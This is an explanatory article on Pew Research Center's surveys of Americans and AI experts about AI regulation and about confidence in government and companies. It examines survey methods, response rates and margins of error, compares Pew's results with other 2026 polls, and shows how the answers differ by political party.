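# Pew Research Center's findings on public and expert views of AI regulation

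## How Pew surveys the public and AI experts

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has studied public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021 and surveyed AI experts once, in 2024. About 60% of American adults and 56% of the experts surveyed worry more that the US government will do too little to regulate AI than that it will do too much. Majorities of both groups have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

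Pew is nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder, and studies AI among many other subjects, including elections, religion, the news media and migration. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the public's answers with the experts' and is the source for most of the description of methods below. Six Pew surveys are relevant here.

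| Dates | Who answered | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 US adults | AI and human enhancement technologies |
| July 17–23, 2023 | 5,057 US adults | ChatGPT and other chatbots, including their regulation |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | AI in general, including regulation and confidence in government and companies |
| August 14–October 31, 2024 | 1,013 AI experts living in the US | Many of the same questions |
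| March 24–30, 2025 | 3,605 US adults | Trust in the US, the EU and China to regulate AI (US part of a 25-country study) |
| February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Chatbots, smart devices, AI's expected effects, and confidence in government and companies |

Pew's surveys covered different topics and asked different questions. The 2021 study, published in March 2022, covered AI together with technologies such as gene editing (Pew Research Center, 2022). The 2023 survey was reported in Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT*, and its only regulation question was about chatbots. The topline (the published table of exact wordings and answers) shows that Pew put this question only to the 3,813 people who had heard of ChatGPT (Pew Research Center, 2023). The 2025 question, in Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), *How People Around the World View AI*, was about trust in particular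 countries and the EU to regulate AI. The best comparison over time is between August 2024 and February 2026, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeats the questions about confidence in government and companies. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults about AI in June 2026, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers rivalry between countries, not regulation.

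### The American Trends Panel

All five surveys of the public used the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew chooses whom to invite rather than accepting volunteers, and nearly every adult in the country has some chance of being invited.

Recruitment starts from a list of addresses. The US Postal Service keeps a file of homes that covers somewhere between 90% and 98% of the population, and about once a year Pew draws a random sample of households from it. Each household gets a letter with a small payment in advance. The adult with the next birthday is the one who should reply, which keeps a household from simply putting forward whoever likes surveys. That person completes a recruitment survey, and at the end Pew invites them to join the panel. (Before 2018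 Pew recruited by calling random telephone numbers.)

Choosing people this way also discourages cheating. Online polls that anyone can join attract people, and now AI programs, that click through surveys for money. Pew Research Center (2026) considers panels recruited offline by random sampling "generally immune" to such respondents. According to figures Pew gave in May 2026, a panelist has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $11 for each, so a bot would earn its owner at most about $22 a month.

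Pew sends many of its surveys to only part of the panel. For the August 2024 survey, it selected 5,961 people. It included every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, to have enough people in these groups to analyse, and sampled everyone else at rates that aimed to make the mix resemble the country's. Sixty panelists got the survey a day early as a test. Over the week, 5,195 people answered online and 215 by telephone, in English or Spanish, for $5 to $15 each. These 5,410 usable interviews represent 91% of the people selected. Pew excluded five other respondents for suspicious patterns, such as always picking the first answer.

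The 91% flatters the survey, because it counts only people who were already on the panel. Pew also publishes a cumulative response rate, which goes back to the first letter or phone call. In the recruitment surveys 11% of the people approached responded. Of those whom Pew then invited, 73% agreed to join; 40% of the joiners were still active in August 2024; and 91% of the active members selected for this wave answered it. Multiplying the four gives

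0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 0.029,

or 3%. Most of the loss comes at the very start, but people also drift away later. By November 2021, according to Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology*, 27,199 people had joined the panel at one time or another and 11,492 remained active.

### Why 3% need not mean a wrong answer

A 3% response rate sounds disqualifying. Whether it is depends on how the 3% differ from everyone else, and a little algebra shows why. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, begin from an identity. Let *r* be the share of the population who would respond, *p*₁ the share of responders who hold some opinion and *p*₀ the share of non-responders who hold it. The share in the whole population is then *r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) *p*₀. A poll measures only *p*₁, so leaving chance aside its error is

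*p*₁ − [*r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) *p*₀] = (1 − *r*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If responders and non-responders think alike, the second bracket is zero and so is the error, however small *r* is. A poll with a 30% response rate and a 20-point gap between responders and non-responders will be wrong by 14 points, while a poll with a 3% response rate and a 5-point gap will be wrong by slightly less than 5.

The same identity shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that the gap is small. If Pew knew nothing about the other 97%, a result of 60% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 2% to 99%. But Pew knows a good deal about them and uses that knowledge to weight its results.

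Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others' to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. If college graduates were half of the respondents but 35% of adults, each graduate's answer would count as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate's as 1.3. Pew does this for many characteristics at once. It starts with a base weight that reflects each panelist's chance of recruitment, adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the population, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few people don't sway the result. The targets for age, gender, education, race, region, volunteering and voter registration come from government surveys. Those for religion, frequency of internet use and party affiliation by race come from Pew's own reference survey.

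Weighting corrects for a sample with too many graduates or too few young people. It can't correct for differences between responders and non-responders of the same age, education, race and party, a limit that Dominitz and Manski stress. In surveys about regulation, people who distrust institutions may well be the ones who throw away a letter from a pollster. If so, Pew's figures for distrust of government are, if anything, too low. Weighting by party should correct part of that error, though probably not all of it.

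Some evidence suggests that the remaining bias is modest. In a 2017 study of telephone polls, whose response rates had by then fallen to around 9%, Pew Research Center found the resulting bias "limited in scope" and called the response rate "an unreliable indicator of bias". Pew was judging its own methods, and its findings at 9% may not hold at 3%. But the algebra also shows that the response rate alone doesn't determine whether the bias is large or small.

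### The margin of error

Pew reports a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for its August 2024 survey. This means that if Pew repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 1.6 points of the result from surveying the whole population. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of *n* people, 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), gives 1.3 points for the survey's 5,410 respondents. Most of the difference arises because Pew weights some respondents' answers more than others.

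That loss of precision can be large. The 2021 survey had nearly twice as many respondents but the same 1.6-point margin. For the February 2026 wave, *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the panelists selected responded and that the cumulative response rate was again 3%. That wave also has a margin of 1.6 points. When two waves each have that margin, a change between them has to exceed about 2.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.1 points for the 763 adults under 30 in August 2024.

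The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for people the address file misses, people who don't respond or people who misread the question. In *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (2024), Courtney Kennedy, a survey methodologist at Pew, writes that the published margin is "usually too small" for this reason. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cites studies in which the average total error was closer to twice what the stated margin implied. Those studies looked largely at elections, where polls can be checked against the vote count. Opinions on AI regulation can't be checked this way, so doubling the margin to about 3 points is only a rule of thumb. Even with the doubled margin, a 60% result is still clearly a majority.

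### The survey of AI experts

No address file exists for AI experts, so Pew built its own list. Its researchers, advised by three outside specialists, picked 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and collected the names of everyone who had presented or published at them. Some of the conferences were large research meetings, such as NeurIPS and AAAI. Others dealt with ethics and fairness (FAccT), government, or business uses in finance and health care. Pew counted NeurIPS and its affinity groups, such as Black in AI and Women in ML, as one conference, and included the groups partly to reach people who are under-represented in the field.

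The researchers dropped anyone who appeared to live abroad, which left 8,377 people. They found email addresses for 7,933 of them in conference proceedings or through an email-finding service. Anyone who opened the survey had to confirm that they lived in the United States and did work or research related to AI; 29 people failed that check.

Pew first emailed its survey of AI experts to 200 people on August 14, 2024 and to 400 more the next day, but very few completed it. Pew paused the survey until the autumn term began, hoping academics would be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation. On September 20 it ran an experiment on another 400 people, offering a random half of them a $25 gift card. Based on the result, Pew decided to offer $25 to everyone. The full launch followed on October 3, with three reminders. By the end of the month, 1,013 experts had completed the survey, a response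 rate of 12%, and another 6,850 people had never logged on.

Of the experts who answered, 74% were men and 21% were women. Forty percent were under 30, and 40% were current students. Two-thirds (66%) worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Only 2%, or about 20 people, worked for a government, which is a small number for a survey that asks about regulation. Half were Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to report their views separately.

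Some of the academic tilt probably comes from the list of experts. Proceedings of research conferences name every author of every paper, usually with an email address. For conferences without proceedings, Pew had only the speaker list. The tilt matters for at least one result, because academics and company employees differ in how much confidence they have in companies.

Pew would correct a tilt like this in a survey of the public by weighting the answers. It could not do that for the experts because there is no census of AI experts showing what share are women, students, or employees of private firms, so it left their answers unweighted. Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the answers represent only the experts who responded. A figure such as "56% of experts" therefore means 56% of these 1,013 people.

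Pew reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the expert survey, which is what the standard formula gives for 1,013 people drawn at random. But the sample was not random, because Pew wrote to everyone it could find and about one in eight replied. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, restricts such margins to surveys in which participants have "a known and non-zero chance" of selection. An engineer who spoke at none of the 21 conferences had no chance of being selected. If the 88% who did not reply differed from those who did by 10 points on some question, the result would differ from the view of everyone on Pew's list by almost 9 points, nearly three times the reported margin.

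Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts about their views in more depth. It chose them from the 57% who had said at the end of the survey that they were willing to be interviewed, selecting roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, with a mix of employers. Professional moderators spoke to each expert over Zoom for about half an hour about AI's effects on society, who designs it, bias and regulation. Each expert received $100. The interviews ran from October 18 to November 26, 2024, so some took place before the presidential election and some after, while both surveys were finished before it. Seven of the 30 interviewees were Black, compared with 2% of the experts surveyed. Because Pew chose the interviewees for variety, their quotations don't show how common a view is among experts.

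## Whether government will regulate AI too much or too little

In 2024 Pew asked the public and AI experts the same question about regulation: "Thinking about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States ..." The possible answers were "Go too far regulating its use", "Not go far enough regulating its use" and "Not sure". Pew always put "Not sure" last and varied the order of the other two, because some people lean towards whichever answer they see first.

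Among US adults, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 21% were more concerned that it would go too far, and 21% were not sure. Among the experts, the shares were 56%, 28% and 16%. Fewer than 1% of either group skipped the question.

These numbers come from the toplines at the back of the report by McClain and colleagues. The running text swaps two of them. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the chapter on this question, gives the "not sure" share as 21% for experts and 16% for the public, but then the experts' answers would add up to 105% and the public's to 95%. With the topline figures, both add up to 100%. The topline figures also fit the rest of the survey, where the public is usually less certain than the experts.

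If everyone who was unsure had said that government would go too far in regulating AI, those who said it would not go far enough would still have been the majority, by 58% to 42% among the public and 56% to 44% among the experts.

Similar shares of the public (58%) and experts (56%) worried that regulation would not go far enough, but experts were 7 points more likely to worry that it would go too far. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% of the public and 67% of the experts chose "not far enough."

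### Optimists who want more regulation

Experts and the public differ by only 2 points on whether government will do too little to regulate AI, which is surprising because they disagree so widely about AI itself. McClain and colleagues asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 56% expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% among the public. Asked about themselves, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public.

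Some experts must be optimistic about AI and also worried about too little regulation. The share who expected AI to have a positive effect was 56%, as was the share who said regulation would not go far enough. Even if the 44% who did not expect a positive effect had all chosen "not far enough," another 12% of the sample would have to be optimists who chose it too. That is about one optimist in five, and the true share is probably a good deal higher, since some of the less hopeful experts surely chose "too far" or "not sure."

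Their answers about particular dangers suggest why. Experts were much less worried than the public about losing jobs to AI (25% were extremely or very concerned, against 56%). But the two groups were about equally worried about several kinds of misuse and error, including inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned) and biased decisions (55% of each). Experts were more pessimistic about elections, with 61% expecting AI to do harm over the next 20 years, compared with 50% of the public. Yet 84% of experts expected AI to improve medical care. An expert could expect better diagnoses and still want rules against faked recordings of candidates, though this is an inference, because the survey didn't ask people to explain their answers on regulation.

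The interviews offer some support for the idea that experts can want regulation without having a low opinion of AI. One expert, who worked at a nonprofit, wanted "limited regulations so that we can innovate" and worried that the country would fall behind if it regulated too much, but also thought that having no guardrails at all would be "wild". Another, who worked in government, wanted companies to be transparent and to let people opt out or correct anything that misrepresents them.

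Some members of the general public are also optimistic about AI and still want more regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and asked whether government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that "too little" was the answer of 83% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Most of that last group (53%) thought the amount of regulation was about right, and hardly any thought it excessive. The group is only 7% of the sample, or about 93 people, so its figures could easily be off by 10 points. Still, the pattern is clear enough that pessimists are more likely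 to want more regulation, though many optimists want it too.

An appendix to the 2025 Pew report breaks down expert opinion by gender, age and employer on several subjects, including the 20-year outlook and personal benefit, but not on regulation. The closest question with such a breakdown is about personal control. Among experts, 67% of women and 54% of men wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 61% of those at universities and 50% of those at private companies. If answers on regulation differed as much by employer, a sample split evenly between universities and companies would have produced a figure 2 or 3 points below 56%, which would still be a majority. A sample with more women might well have produced a higher figure.

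### Why 67% to 58% is not a fall

Pew had asked about too much and too little regulation before 2024, but never about AI as a whole. In November 2021 it asked about individual uses, including driverless cars and facial recognition by the police. In July 2023 it asked about chatbots. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* gives the question as "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread, which is your greater concern?" Sixty-seven percent chose the answer that government would not go far enough in regulating their use, 31% chose the answer that it would go too far, and 2% gave no answer.

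This figure is 9 points lower than the 2024 result, but three things changed between the surveys, so the difference is not a one-year drop.

| | Public on chatbots, July 2023 | Public on AI, August 2024 | Experts on AI, August–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Too far | 31% | 21% | 28% |
| Not sure | Not offered | 21% | 16% |
| No answer | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
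| Not far enough, among those who chose a side | 68% | 73% | 67% |

The biggest change was the addition of a "not sure" option. The share of people worried about too much regulation fell by 10 points, about as much as the share worried about too little. One would expect both shares to fall when people without a firm view can choose "not sure" instead. If people had become less worried about weak regulation, the share worried about too much should have gone up.

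One way to correct for this is to count only those who chose a side. The share then rises 5 points, from 68% (67 out of 98) in 2023 to 73% (58 out of 79) in 2024, compared with the apparent fall of 9 points when everyone is counted.

The rise is also uncertain. Excluding the unsure respondents assumes that, if pressed, they would have split in the same proportions as everyone else. If they had split evenly instead, half of the 21% would join each side in 2024, making the result 68.5% to 31.5%, almost exactly what Pew found in 2023. The two surveys are therefore compatible with a modest rise or no change, depending on how the unsure respondents would have answered.

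The second change was in who answered. The 2023 question went only to the 3,813 people who had heard of ChatGPT, who represented about three-quarters of adults. (An early version of the chart described them as employed adults, and Pew Research Center corrected the label that October.) The 67% of them who held this view amount to about 50% of all adults, but nobody knows what the remaining quarter would have answered. People who hadn't heard of the best-known chatbot might well have had no opinion about regulating it. Comparing that 50% with the later 58% is therefore no better than the first comparison.

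The third change was in the subject, from chatbots to "the use of artificial intelligence". Chatbots are one product, and they were new in July 2023. The broader phrase covers medical software, hiring tools, driverless cars and much else, and people may want each regulated differently. The 2023 wording also told respondents that chatbots were becoming more widespread, which may have led some to want more oversight. Arithmetic cannot correct for these differences, so the comparison supports only the broad finding that a clear majority in both surveys worried more about too little regulation than too much.

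### What "not far enough" means

The question is about which of two mistakes people fear more, and their answers depend partly on what they expect government to do. Two people who both want just one new law, requiring labels on AI-generated video, can answer differently. One who expects Congress to pass nothing would answer "not far enough", while one who expects Congress to pass the labelling law and a dozen others would answer "too far". People who want different policies can also give the same answer. Someone who would ban most uses of AI and someone who would be content with labels can both answer "not far enough". Someone who expects the regulator to be incompetent might fear either clumsy rules or none.

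The question also has no option for people who expect government to regulate AI about the right amount. They have to choose the mistake they fear more, however little they fear it, or say they are not sure. The 21% of the public who chose "not sure" probably include some of them, along with people who have never thought about the matter.

For these reasons, the 58% doesn't measure support for any particular law. Other pollsters have asked about specific proposals. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, voters in political battlegrounds strongly favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test for AI models. Such answers have a different weakness, because a proposal for safety tests sounds attractive when no one mentions what it would cost or slow down. Pew's question at least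 makes people weigh one risk against another.

### Polls with other wordings in 2026

If Pew's majority were a product of its wording, it should disappear when others ask differently. Three polls from 2026 suggest that it doesn't.

The Annenberg survey described above is the most useful check because its wording avoids two of the problems with Pew's. Respondents judged what government had already done, so they didn't have to predict anything, and they could choose "about the right amount". Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. These results are from the earlier of two waves. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the second, from June and July.

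The majority is slightly larger than Pew's, but the minority on the other side is much smaller. Only 8% told Annenberg that there had been too much regulation, while 21% told Pew in 2024 that they feared there would be. Part of that gap may be real change over 18 months, but someone can also think that government has not overreached so far and still worry that it will. The way a pollster frames the question seems to strongly affect the size of the minority, but it has much less effect on whether there is a majority.

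Navigator Research asked more directly whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, reports that 66% wanted more, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is politically aligned and has described its work as developing "winning progressive messages" as well as polling, so it has an interest in finding that regulation is popular. But its 66% is within a point of Annenberg's figure, which makes it easier to believe. Like Annenberg, it found majority support in both parties.

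Navigator also found that 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation. This is further evidence that the demand doesn't come only from people who dislike AI or have never tried it.

People who tell a pollster they want more regulation may not care enough about it to vote on it. When Navigator Research asked people in the same poll to pick five priorities for the president and Congress, 21% included AI, three times the share in December 2025, while 61% included inflation and the cost of living.

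The third poll is about the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Pew Research Center found much the same in February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

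Such answers are weaker evidence about regulation than the other two polls, since a person can dislike the pace of AI and still not want government to set it. But about eight in ten AP-NORC respondents also said government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Government would probably need some regulation to do either, although respondents didn't have to say what kind they would accept.

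### Whether the 2024 figures still hold

Pew's main reports from its two 2026 surveys on AI contain no newer result on whether government will go too far or not far enough in regulating AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a later report from the June survey, doesn't contain one either. It found that people will accept AI for many tasks as long as a human checks its work. Pew may still publish a newer figure, because it is holding back further questions from the June survey for now, according to the survey's topline, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

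Responses to the questions that Pew did repeat in June show no sign that the public has become less worried about AI. The share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52%, compared with 51% in August 2024. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years had risen from 64% to 71%. Given these findings and the Annenberg and Navigator results, the 58% probably has not fallen much and may well have risen.

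Pew has less data on the experts, whose 56% comes from a single survey in late 2024, before that year's presidential election. The question was about what "the U.S. government" will do, so a change of administration can change people's answers even if their views of AI stay the same. The experts were also judging the AI of 2024, and more capable systems since then could have made them more worried about either too much or too little regulation. The public's answers are a poor guide to which, because the two groups see the technology so differently.

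## Confidence in government and companies to handle AI

People can fear that government will do too little about AI without believing that it would do the job well, so Pew asked about confidence separately. In 2024 it asked the public and the experts how much confidence they had "in the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Both questions offered five levels of confidence, from "a great deal" to "none", plus "not sure". Pew randomised the order of the questions and reversed the scale for some respondents.

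When asked how much confidence they had in government to handle AI, 62% of the public answered "not too much" or "none", and 59% gave those answers about companies. Among the experts, the shares were 53% for government and 55% for companies. The full answers below come from the toplines published by McClain and colleagues and, for the public's answers in February 2026, by Pew Research Center (2026).

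| % | Government: public 2024 | Government: public 2026 | Government: experts 2024 | Companies: public 2024 | Companies: public 2026 | Companies: experts 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Quite a bit | 5 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Some | 22 | 20 | 30 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Not too much | 41 | 41 | 44 | 39 | 38 | 39 |
| None | 21 | 26 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 16 |
| Not sure | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
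| No answer | 1 | Under 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lack confidence | 62 | 67 | 53 | 59 | 59 | 55 |

Few people had much confidence in government or companies to handle AI. In 2024, 7% of the public chose one of the top two answers about government, and 8% did so about companies. Experts were somewhat more confident, at 13% and 16%. Another 22% to 30% of respondents had "some" confidence, and comparisons with other polls depend heavily on how one counts them.

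Experts were about equally likely to lack confidence in government (53%) and in companies (55%), but more had no confidence at all in companies (16%) than in government (9%). Among the public, the share with no confidence at all was almost the same for both, at 20% and 21%.

By February 2026 the share of the public lacking confidence in government had risen from 62% to 67%, while the share for companies was still 59%. Pew Research Center describes the rise as slight, but 5 points is about twice what chance would plausibly produce between two surveys of this size. The whole increase was in the share answering "none", which went from 21% to 26%. The totals would be the same whether 5% of adults moved directly from "some" to "none" or one group moved from "some" to "not too much" while another moved from "not too much" to "none".

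Nor does the steady 59% for companies mean that nobody changed their mind, because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions on both questions.

### Other Pew findings on companies

Pew had asked about companies and AI earlier, in a May 2023 survey on data privacy. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023), 2% of respondents trusted companies "a great deal" to make responsible decisions about using AI in their products, 22% trusted them "some", 41% "very little" and 30% "not at all". The last two add up to 71%, but Pew reports 70%, presumably because it added the figures before rounding them.

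The drop from 70% in 2023 to 59% in 2024 probably reflects a difference in who was asked rather than a recovery in trust. Pew put the 2023 question only to the 87% of adults who had heard at least a little about AI, so the 70% represents about 61% of all adults. That figure would be higher if any of the remaining 13% also distrusted companies. The wording also changed, from "trust" to "confidence" and from companies in general to US companies, so a difference of a few points in either direction wouldn't mean much.

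Of the same people, 81% expected companies to use the personal information they gather with AI in ways that would make people uncomfortable, but 62% also expected some of those uses to make life easier.

Pew's newest figure on the industry comes from a broader question that wasn't about AI. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of adults in November 2026 had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a local news report. Technology leaders are only some of the people who run companies that use AI, but the result makes it less likely that the 59% is a quirk of how Pew words its questions on AI.

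### Experts at universities and at companies

The experts' 55% figure for companies should be read with more caution because their answers varied greatly by where they worked. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was smaller for government, with 56% of university and college experts and 48% of private-company experts lacking confidence.

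Roughly 670 of the experts worked at universities and 210 at private companies. If they were random samples, a difference between the two groups would need to be nearly 8 points to be unlikely to occur by chance. The 21-point difference on companies is far larger. The 8-point difference on government is right at the limit, and McClain and colleagues treat the two groups' views of government as similar.

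Suppose Pew had instead reached equal numbers from each sector, with each group answering as it did. The share lacking confidence in companies would then be

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 39% = 49.5%,

or about 50% rather than 55%. The majority disappears. For government, the same calculation gives 52%, so that majority survives, though only just.

In a sample of these two groups, academics would have to make up more than about 52% for a majority to lack confidence in companies. For government, 25% would be enough. Nobody knows what mix would represent AI experts as a whole, so the finding that most of them lack confidence in companies applies only to a mostly academic sample.

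It's not obvious which group to believe. People inside companies see more of how decisions get made, but they also have reasons to think well of their employers. Even so, 39% of them have doubts about the sector that pays them, which is a large share. One interviewee at a private company told Pew that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that it weighed heavily in what they pursued or how quickly they released it.

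### Why another Pew survey looks less gloomy

Pew found much less distrust in a survey conducted between the two in the table. Poushter and colleagues report that in March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Taken at face value, the three surveys show distrust falling from 62% to 47% in seven months, then rising to 67% over the next eleven.

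Much of the difference comes from which answers count as trust. The 2025 results have four levels of trust (a lot, some, not too much and none), with "not sure" as a separate answer, and Pew's 44% combines "a lot" and "some." On the confidence questions, "some" is the middle of five answers, and headline figures for people with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence exclude it. Counting "some" as confidence in the 2024 survey would raise the share with confidence in government from 7% to 29%.

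That still leaves a gap of 15 points between 29% and 44%. The position of "some" could explain part of it. "Some" looks neutral as the third of five options but mildly positive as the second of four, where people without strong feelings may well choose it. The scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the 2023 question about companies also had four levels with "some" in second place, and only 24% of respondents were counted as trusting.

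A new administration had also taken office, and Pew asked about the European Union and China in the same survey, which may have made the United States look better by comparison.

Comparisons between countries are more reliable because Pew asked the same question in each one. Pew summarises the results by the median, the middle figure when the 25 countries are put in order.

| % | Trust | Do not trust |
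|---|---|---|
| Own country (25-country median) | 55 | 32 |
| EU (25-country median) | 53 | 34 |
| US (25-country median) | 37 | 48 |
| China (25-country median) | 27 | 60 |
| Americans on the US | 44 | 47 |
| Americans on the EU | 43 | 40 |
| Americans on China | 13 | 76 |

In the U.S., 44% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 55% in the typical country. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own government, and fewer distrusted the EU, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

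Part of the gap between Americans and people in other countries may come from how Pew surveyed them. Most Americans answered online, while people in most other countries were interviewed by phone or in person, and people often give more positive answers to an interviewer than they do online.

### Wanting regulation from a government people doubt

In August 2024, 58% of the public worried that government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 62% lacked confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. These topline results don't establish that most Americans want more regulation from a government they don't trust to provide it.

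Pew put both questions to the same people, so a little arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap. Some 42% did not answer "not far enough", and 38% did not lack confidence. Even if these were entirely different people, together they would make up only 80% of the sample. The other 20%, at least, must have given both answers:

58% + 62% − 100% = 20%.

The overlap could be as high as 58%, if everyone who worried about too little regulation also lacked confidence in the regulator. If the two answers were independent, it would be 0.58 × 0.62, or about 36%. Only the raw data, which record each person's answers together, can show the actual overlap. The toplines narrow the experts' overlap even less, to between 9% and 53%.

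Pew's 2023 privacy survey shows that it can be common to want more regulation while having little trust in government oversight. In the survey, 72% of adults wanted more regulation of what companies can do with customers' personal information, and 70% had little or no trust that government would hold the leaders of social media companies accountable for misusing such data. At least 42% of adults must therefore have held both views.

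People can consistently worry about too little regulation of AI and lack confidence in government to regulate it, and they could arrive at these views in several ways. The simplest is to doubt that government will act at all. That doubt leads to both views, so the two questions pick up the same opinion. The Next Web (2026) interprets the 67% this way, suggesting that Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI "appears to have registered with the public". But confidence fell in only one party, and if inaction were the main cause, one would expect it to have fallen in both.

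Other people may expect government to act, but badly. One university expert thought regulation was very important but told Pew that members of Congress at hearings on AI "don't understand it at all", and doubted that they could bring in enough people who did. The October 2026 poll by Navigator Research fits this view, since the regulators people trusted most were independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. That option is easy to like, but independent experts can't regulate anything unless government gives them the power.

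The doubts may instead come from a general distrust of the federal government. The international study offers good evidence for this, since in most of the countries supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust in foreign powers to regulate AI also varied with people's general opinion of them. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable one. But distrust of a particular government doesn't explain everything, because Americans seem to doubt the alternatives as well. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports little confidence in either party to manage AI.

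Distrust of companies can explain why people want more regulation, but general distrust of government can't by itself. A person who expects companies to behave irresponsibly may prefer a clumsy regulator to none, much as people want a police force even when they think poorly of the one they have. By the same calculation as before, at least 21% of the public lacked confidence in both government and companies in 2024, and at least 26% did in 2026.

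The raw data could help choose between these explanations. If people mainly doubt that government will act, those who answered "not far enough" should be especially likely to lack confidence, which would put the overlap well above 36%. If the lack of confidence comes mostly from people who dislike both government and its rules, the overlap should be below 36%. It would be harder to distinguish doubts about competence from doubts about action, because a person with either doubt could give the same two answers.

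## How answers differ by political party

When Pew asked about AI regulation in August 2024, majorities of both parties worried more that government would do too little than that it would do too much. The shares were 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, according to McClain and colleagues. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as part of it.)

A year earlier, the parties had been further apart on chatbots. Pew Research Center found that among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. The magazine Governing reported that 39% of Republicans and about a quarter of Democrats had the opposite worry.

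The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 16 points in 2023 to 9 in 2024, but the parties may not have converged, because only the 2024 question offered "not sure" as an answer. If a fifth of each party chose it, then among those who took a side, 80% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans would have chosen "not far enough", a gap of 11 points. The equivalent gap in 2023 was 15 points. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a change of 4 or 5 points.

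### Larger differences in 2021

The parties differed much more sharply on Pew's 2021 questions, each of which was about a single technology. Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* reports that 59% of Republicans worried more that government would go too far in regulating them, while 69% of Democrats worried more that it would not go far enough. The table also includes results from Pew's *5 key themes in Americans' views about AI and human enhancement* and from *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022).

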